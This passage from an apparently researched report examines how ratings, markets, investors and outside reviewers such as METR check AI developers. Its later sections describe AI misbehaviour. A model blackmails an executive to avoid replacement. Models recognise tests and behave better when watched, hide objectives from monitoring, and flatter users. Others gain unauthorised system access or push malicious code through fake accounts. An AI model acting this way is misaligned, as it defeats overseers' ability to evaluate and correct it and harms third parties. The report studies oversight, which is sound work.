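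A rating of outcomes would count incidents per million uses, much as Waymo counts crashes per million miles. It would need a common definition of an incident and reliable figures for use, but Wan and colleagues found that use and its effects after release are among the subjects companies disclose least about. It would also be slow, because rare incidents take a long time to accumulate. A rating of policies is a proxy for a rating of outcomes, but with so few companies it is hard to test how good a proxy it is. With nine companies, the correlation between grades and later incident rates would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

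### Have ratings changed what companies do?

The best evidence that ratings can change company behavior in time comes from the second Transparency Index, in May 2024. The index asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some set up internal procedures for doing so. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in seven months, fast enough to influence decisions about the next model.

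In 2025 the average score fell back to 41, and according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports dropped from 74% to 30%. Scores fell partly because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and had added four companies that scored badly. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But there were also real reversals. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

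Even a company's rank can change quickly. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. A customer still relying on the 2023 ranking in 2025 would have been badly misled about disclosure, though changes to the indicators may explain some of the shift.

The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking puts pressure on the worst performers but little on the rest. Stanford HAI likewise attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

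There is less evidence for the Safety Index. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in July after publishing a fuller safety framework, but approaching American and European compliance deadlines may have been the reason. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, yet Anthropic kept first place. A company that leads a ranking can lower its standards without losing its position if its competitors do the same.

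### Anthropic's pause pledge and the November statement

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in September 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company hoped that competitors would follow, in what it called a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so to some extent, adopting broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also credits the policy with making it build stronger filters, activated in May 2025, against help with chemical and biological weapons.

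On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It had supported a laboratory trial to settle the question of biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The new policy includes nonbinding public goals and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review of the reports in some circumstances.

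According to Semafor, one executive gave a blunter reason, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the race problem from the beginning of the section. A promise to stop is hardest to keep when rivals are close, which is also when outsiders would most want the company to keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Trust matters for the replacement too, because goals that a company can revise at will depend even more on its reputation.

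Critics objected within days, but the most prominent attack on Anthropic's reputation came almost nine months later. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the February change and also accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

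The signatories include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the seven experts on its panel. The institute had ranked Anthropic first in July. Signing is compatible with that ranking, because no company scored above C− for its plans to control the most dangerous future systems. The ranking can help a customer choose between developers, but a legislator deciding whether any of them should go ahead needs to know whether the best is good enough. Some signatories, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, also have competing interests.

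Anthropic rejects the charge. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and remained true to that vision. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came 12 days after the statement, but the timing alone is poor evidence that the critics caused the pause.

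### Reputation registries for AI agents

AI agents that trade services with one another could build track records much faster than companies do. An agent that handles 1,000 jobs a day could collect 3,000 ratings in three days. Under the rule of three, a clean record of that length would put its failure rate below about one in a thousand, as long as the ratings were genuine and independent.

A proposed standard called ERC-8004 is meant to make such records public. Its software has been running since January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. *AgentValve* (2026) describes its three registries. One holds agents' identities, another collects feedback from other agents, and the third lets an agent request independent verification of its work.

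So far the feedback is nearly useless. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the standard on three blockchains, found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. A single feedback record was enough to fake a reputation, and it cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain. On all three, the researchers found widespread signs of Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many identities that praise one another. *AgentValve* reports that when researchers removed the suspect reviewers, between 16% and 87% of rated agents had no feedback left, depending on the set of records.

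Friedman and Resnick's remedies would help here. If an agent can steal $100 and return under a new name, a new name has to cost at least about $100 to deter it. A fee that high would also keep out small honest traders. Requiring proof that a transaction took place would stop the crudest fakes, though colluding agents could still trade with one another to produce the proof. *AgentValve* instead limits the damage. Each agent decides how much to risk on the agents it trusts, and a cheat who invents a thousand identities cannot increase the total that honest agents have put at risk.

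Even an honestly run registry could miss the failures that matter most. An owner can replace the model behind a highly rated agent overnight and keep the agent's name. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends replacing the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, so that one extreme rating cannot distort the score. That is a sensible defence against fake ratings, but the median would also hide a single disaster among 99 good jobs. A registry would need to record serious incidents separately from ordinary satisfaction ratings, and investigate them before counting them.

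## Customers, investors and market prices

A bad reputation starts to cost a developer money when customers leave or investors sell its shares. More slowly, traders who judge risks accurately win money from those who don't, until the accurate traders have enough to set the price.

| Channel | What people can observe | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | Failures in their own work, prices, published test results | Hours to about six months after deciding to switch |
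| Investors reprice the company | News, company filings, sales figures | Minutes to days after the news |
| Better-informed traders gain wealth | Whether their past bets paid off | Years |

Insiders aside, none of these people can see a developer's unreleased models or its internal alerts.

### What customers notice

Customers know a good deal about failures that hurt them. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 31% of 685 chief information officers surveyed in eight countries had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected their business or customers. In Britain the figure was 53%. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, commissioned the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

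There is less evidence that customers leave. In June 2026, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. That figure combines the spending lost from customers who left with the extra spending by those who stayed. Spending would also be up 40% if customers accounting for 5% of sales had left and the rest were spending 47% more, so an investor watching the total could easily miss a loss of that size.

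Switching can also take a long time. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. GPT-5.5 stayed in ChatGPT for slightly less than six months.

DoorDash gave the estimate to a joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the report concentrates on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' account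 of why companies choose these models is plausible, although three companies are not a representative sample and the committees' Republican chairmen were making a case for American alternatives. It also fits an older case. In 2012 another House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

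Even if customers left, the Chinese developers might lose little revenue. Airbnb uses a customised Chinese model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, yet Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer. That may change, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The people harmed by an AI product may not be its customers. The committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The banks had no purchases to cancel, and the attacker had no reason to stop using the product.

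Customers can even punish a company for restraint. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

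### The market selection hypothesis

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can favour sensible behaviour even when nobody plans it. Profitable firms survive, whether through foresight or luck, and the rest disappear. The market selection hypothesis applies the same idea to traders. Those with mistaken beliefs lose money to those with accurate ones, so accurate beliefs eventually determine prices.

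Suppose the true chance that a developer has a serious incident in any quarter is 10%. Most traders believe it is 2%, and the traders who know the truth hold 5% of the wealth. Each quarter, traders can buy claims that pay $1 if an incident happens and claims that pay $1 if it doesn't. Each trader divides all their wealth between the two types in proportion to the probabilities they believe, which maximizes long-run growth if those beliefs are right.

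When an incident happens, accurate traders receive 0.10/0.02, or five times, as much per dollar as mistaken ones. In a quiet quarter they receive 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92 times as much. The logarithm of their relative wealth therefore grows each quarter by an average of

0.10 ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.084.

This is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the mistaken ones, in nats per quarter. The accurate traders start with one nineteenth of the others' wealth, so reaching parity takes about

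ln 19 / 0.084 ≈ 35 quarters,

or almost nine years. Anthropic would release about 53 Opus models in that time at its recent pace.

The price of the incident claim is the average belief weighted by wealth, so it starts at 2.4 cents and is still too low, at 6 cents, when the two groups are equally rich. Accurate traders take about 61 quarters to reach 90% of the wealth, which brings the price to 9.2 cents. Their share falls until the first incident. There is a 43% chance that the first two years pass without one, which would reduce their share from 5% to 2.6%.

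These wealth shares change exactly as an investigator's beliefs would if the investigator initially gave the higher risk estimate a 5% chance of being correct. Trading on past incidents redistributes money but adds no evidence, so it cannot correct the price faster than the information rate allows. Mistaken traders may change their minds before they lose their money, which would correct the price sooner, but they have to learn from the same few incidents.

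The hypothesis needs strong assumptions. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that if people can trade claims on every possible outcome (a complete market), which traders survive in the long run depends only on their beliefs and patience, so accuracy alone is not enough. In the example, accurate traders who spent an extra 8% of their wealth each quarter would gain no ground. If some claims are missing, the hypothesis can fail, and traders' attitudes to risk can also decide who survives.

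Apart from prediction markets, traders have few ways to bet on whether a particular AI developer will have a serious incident. Shares are a poor substitute because their price also depends on sales growth, competition and interest rates, so a trader who is right about a company's safety can still lose money. Outsiders could not trade Anthropic's shares on an exchange until November 2026. And nobody could collect on a correct bet that AI would cause human extinction.

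Selection can also make a good price worse. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market which rewards only the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors. If the true chance is 10%, and two equally rich traders believe 5% and 15%, the price starts at the correct 10 cents. But the trader who believes 15% is closer to the truth in relative entropy and eventually owns nearly everything, which moves the price to about 15 cents. With these numbers, this would take many decades, so it is more a flaw in the theory than a practical danger.

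### Can informed traders borrow?

Accurate traders may be able to start correcting the price before they are rich, by borrowing or managing other people's money. In the example, borrowing twice their own wealth from the other traders would give them control of 15% of the money and raise the price from 2.4 cents to 3.2. They would have to borrow nine times their own wealth to raise it to 6 cents.

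Borrowing makes it much harder to survive the wait. Suppose a fund with $100 million borrows $200 million and invests it all as an accurate trader would at the starting price. It loses about 8% of the total in each quiet quarter, so five in a row would use up its own $100 million, even before interest. There is a 59% chance that the first five quarters are all quiet, so the fund would probably go bust despite being right.

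Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described the general problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Investors who can't evaluate a fund's reasoning judge it by its results, so they may withdraw their money after losses, just when prices are most wrong. A fund that bets on rare AI incidents would report losses in most quarters. Borrowing to make a bet works much better when the evidence will come out soon, such as a damaging report due within two weeks.

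Regulators may also have good reasons to restrict these bets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) considers when borrowing limits and transaction costs improve welfare among people who hold different beliefs. These restrictions protect mistaken traders from ruin, but they also make it harder for informed traders to correct a price.

### How share prices react to incidents

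Researchers measure investors' reactions with event studies. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains, they first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, using about a year of earlier prices. The abnormal return is the share's actual return around the event minus the return that this relationship predicts. If a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −1.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

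*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports the most dramatic result for AI incidents, an average short-term loss of 21.04%, but it looked at only five American financial companies. The rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days. One company's collapse could account for most of that average. For example, a 90% fall at one company and 4% falls at the other four would give about the same figure. Companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow, so some may have been in trouble anyway.

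Share prices usually fall by closer to 1% after ordinary cyberattacks. If the shares typically moved 2.5% a day, a study would need about 150 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. There are far too few listed frontier developers for a study of that size.

Event studies also start measuring late. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) measures returns from the day before a company files its official notice to five trading days after. American listed companies generally have four business days to file once they decide that an incident is material, so the break-in may have happened weeks earlier. A sharp fall on the day of the news is evidence that investors had not known about the risk, because otherwise the price would already have been lower.

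Investors react quickly to news about what AI can do. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined the three trading days around news about AI agents on 24 February 2026. Share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the new technology threatened most directly. Trading in service vendors' shares roughly doubled, but so did trading in the comparison group, which is one reason the paper treats its findings as exploratory. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives a similar example, in which shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic announced a product for legal work. Investors could make these quick judgments about competition by reading an announcement, but they could not have found a hidden fault in a model that way.

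The incidents of 2026 provide little direct evidence about safety. OpenAI had no listed shares whose price could fall after the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *AI labs have a trust problem*, reports that many people thought the episode was marketing. An incident could even raise a company's value if investors took it as proof of a powerful product.

Two price movements later in the year are hard to interpret. On 14 September the Nasdaq index fell about 1% in early trading after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Companies that supply AI infrastructure fell furthest, which suggests that investors were worried about lost orders. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares opened about 7% higher. Investors may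 have welcomed the caution, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company had circulated all weekend, so the rise cannot be confidently attributed to the delay.

### What Anthropic told investors

Company filings could in principle give investors earlier warning than incidents do. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, about three and a half weeks before its shares began trading. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In that section, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that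 its ability to measure their alignment may decline. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that safeguards against misuse "are incomplete".

These are remarkable disclosures for a company to make to people about to buy its shares, but they are of limited use for pricing the shares. Investors can sue over a material risk that a company leaves out, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. An investor cannot tell from a long list of dangers how likely any of them is, or whether this month's model is more dangerous than the last.

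Critics disagree about what Anthropic's IPO filing leaves out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to anyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. An investor who believes this has a financial reason to oppose the restraint that many safety researchers want.

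Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). This rise does not prove that investors ignored the warnings, because the offer price may already have allowed for them and new shares often rise on their first day.

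Shareholders who became worried could sell, but they could not replace the management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. This protects the company from shareholders who want it to move faster and from any who want it to slow down. A low share price would still make raising money more expensive. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering and about $800 billion of computing commitments, so this pressure would probably build over years.

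### Market discipline at banks

Economists have studied this kind of pressure most thoroughly at banks, where depositors and bondholders can lose money if managers take too many risks. Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu (1996) found that the interest rates on certain American bank bonds came to reflect each bank's own risks during the 1980s, as investors stopped counting on a government rescue. Investors can evidently judge risk when they have detailed accounts to read and their own money at stake. But Robert Bliss and Flannery (2002) found little evidence that shareholders and bondholders regularly changed what managers did. Someone with power over the company still has to respond when the price of its shares or bonds falls.

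Investors and depositors can take months to act on a risk that is already public, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank. By the autumn of 2022, about four months before the bank failed, its accounts showed about $16 billion of unrealised losses on bonds, roughly as much as its entire equity. Its shares had already fallen a long way, along with much of the technology sector, but most depositors stayed. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

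AI developers publish nothing as informative as a bank's accounts. They also have no close equivalent of depositors, who can demand all their money back at once. An AI company's customers can stop buying, but that threatens its growth more than its survival, at least while it has plenty of cash.

Banks also provide some of the best evidence on harm to outsiders. In theory, an incident should reduce a company's market value only by what the company itself expects to lose. If an incident does $10 billion of harm, and the developer expects to pay $500 million in damages and lose $200 million of business, the developer's market value should fall by $700 million. For a company worth $500 billion, that is 0.14%, too little to notice on an ordinary trading day.

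John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo tested this with penalties that British regulators imposed on financial companies, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). When a company had wronged its customers or investors, its market value fell by almost nine times the penalty on average. The announcement of a penalty for harming third parties had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on the share price. AI companies may differ, but a developer whose model helps a stranger attack a bank looks much more like a company that has harmed third parties. Investors would then have little reason to value its shares less unless they expected a court or regulator to make it pay.

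## Testing and outside review before release

Testing a model before release avoids having to wait for harm to occur. The developer, or an outsider it invites, measures a quick proxy that should predict the slower outcome. Most tests fit into the weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the results can arrive in time for the release decision. Showing that the proxy predicts the harm is much harder than getting results in time.

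### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an amateur attack a water company. Getting from that worry to a release decision takes five steps:

1. Name the harm. An amateur uses the model to cut off a town's water.
2. Choose a measurable precursor. The model breaks into copies of industrial control systems.
3. Test for it. The model gets 200 attempts, with its safeguards off in case attackers find a way round them.
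4. Set a threshold before seeing the results. More than two successes mean that the model needs extra protection before release.
5. Argue from the result to the decision. The developer explains why a model that rarely breaks into the copies would be little help against a real plant.

A threshold is of little use if the measurement is too imprecise to show which side of it a model is on. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was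 low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Tests also provide almost no information once every new model scores near the maximum. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated in this way.

A developer that writes out the fifth step in full produces a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains something close to a safety case for AI, with eight main claims about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer does not want). They include claims that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's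 behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model had the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers more likely.

Claims like these support each other less than they seem to. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is 2%. But a misaligned model that has hidden its misalignment from the tests is probably also good at hiding it from the monitoring. If the safeguards would fail against such a model 90% of the time, the risk is 4.5%.

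Part of Anthropic's argument also relies on experience with its earlier models, so that part weakens as new models become less like them. Anthropic also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such reports should pay more attention to misalignment that spreads while models are in use. A test of a single fresh copy of a model could miss this spread.

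### When does a proxy predict the outcome?

A proxy is valid for a release decision only if changes in it predict changes in the outcome, including for the new model. Drug regulators have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are proxies such as tumour size that they use in place of survival. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials.

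The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in May 2001 because it sharply reduced the number of cancerous cells in patients' blood and bone marrow, and converted this to full approval about two and a half years later. In a long-running trial, about 83% of patients who started on the drug were alive after ten years. Cell counts worked well as a proxy because imatinib blocks the protein that drives the disease, and doctors were measuring the diseased cells directly.

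In a large trial, the heart drugs encainide and flecainide increased deaths among patients who had had a heart attack. Such patients are more likely to die if they have frequent irregular heartbeats, and both drugs suppressed those beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, then gave them either a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 8.3% of those on the drugs died, against 3.5% of those on the placebo. Researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, three and a half years after the FDA had approved flecainide.

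The two cases differ in what the drugs did apart from changing the proxy. Let Δ*S* be the change in the proxy, *β* the effect of each unit of that change on the outcome, and *δ* every effect that bypasses the proxy. The change in the outcome is then

Δ*Y* = *β*Δ*S* + *δ*.

The heart drugs' Δ*S* looked excellent, but the drugs could also provoke fatal heart rhythms, which made *δ* large and harmful. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard that requires a valid surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

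Training can improve an AI model's results on alignment tests without improving its behavior. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or merely taught it to do well on these tests. OpenAI had a milder failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o did well in standard tests and pleased a small group of trial users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The updated model flattered people so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later.

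That proxy failed quickly because flattery is common. For rare harms, developers would need to compare test scores with outcomes across many models, and most models are retired before the outcomes appear. Drug companies have the same problem over longer periods. Julia Beaver and colleagues (2018) found that, of 93 cancer treatments approved early over 25 years, companies had confirmed a benefit for 51, after a median of 3.4 years. Anthropic would release about 21 Opus models in 3.4 years. Developers can therefore validate proxies for everyday faults, but for catastrophes they have to rely mostly on theory and smaller failures with similar causes.

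### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. The assessment was as of 15 July 2026 and mainly covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic was using only internally.

METR's verdict on this rating appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. A year earlier, METR had also used interviews and written answers from staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That review assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage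 Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first argument of this type.

The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

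Jurkovic and colleagues were therefore relying on the reason most likely to stop holding for a new model, which may inherit its predecessor's safeguards but will almost certainly be more capable. METR's review came out 97 days after the date it described. Anthropic took the first 30 days to publish its report, a gap that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, already considered long, and METR took the other 67. In the meantime Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

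Models may also be changing more between releases than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, the models improved about as much in those 97 days as they previously would have in six months. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible, so the equivalent could be anywhere from four to ten months.

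Outside review can be much faster, as the dates in METR's list of publications show.

| What METR assessed | Release, or date described | METR published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 12 Mar 2026 | 35 days after |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 26 Jun 2026 | 13 days before |
| Misalignment risk from Anthropic's July models | 15 Jul 2026 | 20 Oct 2026 | 97 days after |
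| Automated-research risk from the same models | 15 Jul 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | 113 days after |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 22 Sep 2026 | Same day |

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 before deployment, without having to wait for their developers to finish long written arguments. The slower reviews examined such arguments. They could not inform the release of the models they covered, but they could still influence the next report or the next model's safeguards.

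### Models that recognise tests

Passing a test is weak evidence if the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. In March, METR (2026) made this its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. Anthropic now lists this problem among the limits of its own argument and concedes that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations by showing them transcripts of both. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human comparison group. That model is now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at telling the two apart.

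A model can behave very differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested. The runs were grouped by the model's own statements, so the experiment doesn't prove that its belief caused the difference.

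The same question arises in the UK institute's incident with Mythos 5, in which newer models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. When asked separately, Mythos 5 often said that such an attack would be harmful, so asking a model what it thinks of an action is evidently a poor substitute for watching what it does.

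Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the test. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A test exposes the tendency 90% of the time, and safe models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 1.1%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well when it did, a pass reduces the chance only to 8.4%. The evidence from one pass falls from 2.3 nats to 0.2.

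More tests help only if the model doesn't recognise them all. If a dangerous model recognises each test independently of the others, ten passes reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to 1.5%. If there is instead an 80% chance that a dangerous model recognises every test of this kind, ten passes reduce it only to 8.2%. A thousand passes would leave it at the same figure, so a reviewer would need a different kind of test.

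One way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a method that takes past conversations with users, removes personal details and has a new model write the next reply. Such tests look realistic because they consist mostly of real conversations. They are good for measuring common faults in chat, but much less informative about agents working for hours with real tools, or about dangerous situations that have never come up.

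Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A model that learns to treat strange situations as tests may therefore be more dangerous when such a situation is real.

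### Time pressure and the choice of reviewer

Some flaws take longer to find than the review lasts. If a reviewer needs *m* working days on average to find a particular flaw, and the daily chance of finding it stays the same however long they have already looked, the chance of finding it within *t* working days is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). For a flaw that takes 20 working days on average, a ten-day review has a 39% chance. Raising that to 95% takes 60 working days, or 12 weeks, which is longer than the usual gap between leading models. Six reviewers could reach 95% in two weeks if they could divide the work perfectly.

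The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, after allowing six months for testing GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A developer under pressure from rivals has a reason to keep testing short, and an outside reviewer who objects may not get access next time.

Developers also usually choose their own reviewers. Suppose five qualified groups each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer that had to accept the first verdict would have a 20% chance of approval, but one that could try all five groups and publish only the best result would have a 67% chance. Requiring developers to announce each review before it starts would remove much of that advantage.

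Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's own governing bodies may not have pressed for more scrutiny either, since the trust that elects most of its board had not requested an outside review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz.

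The criticism about authority is hard to answer, because METR cannot stop a release. The staffing problem may be temporary, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The social ties are a real problem, but a reviewer without any might be hard to find in such a small field. METR harshly criticized a report whose conclusion it accepted, which is some evidence that the ties have not stopped it from speaking critically.

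### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic is responding to the delay by giving reviewers access before there is a finished report to review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but can still require redactions in certain categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

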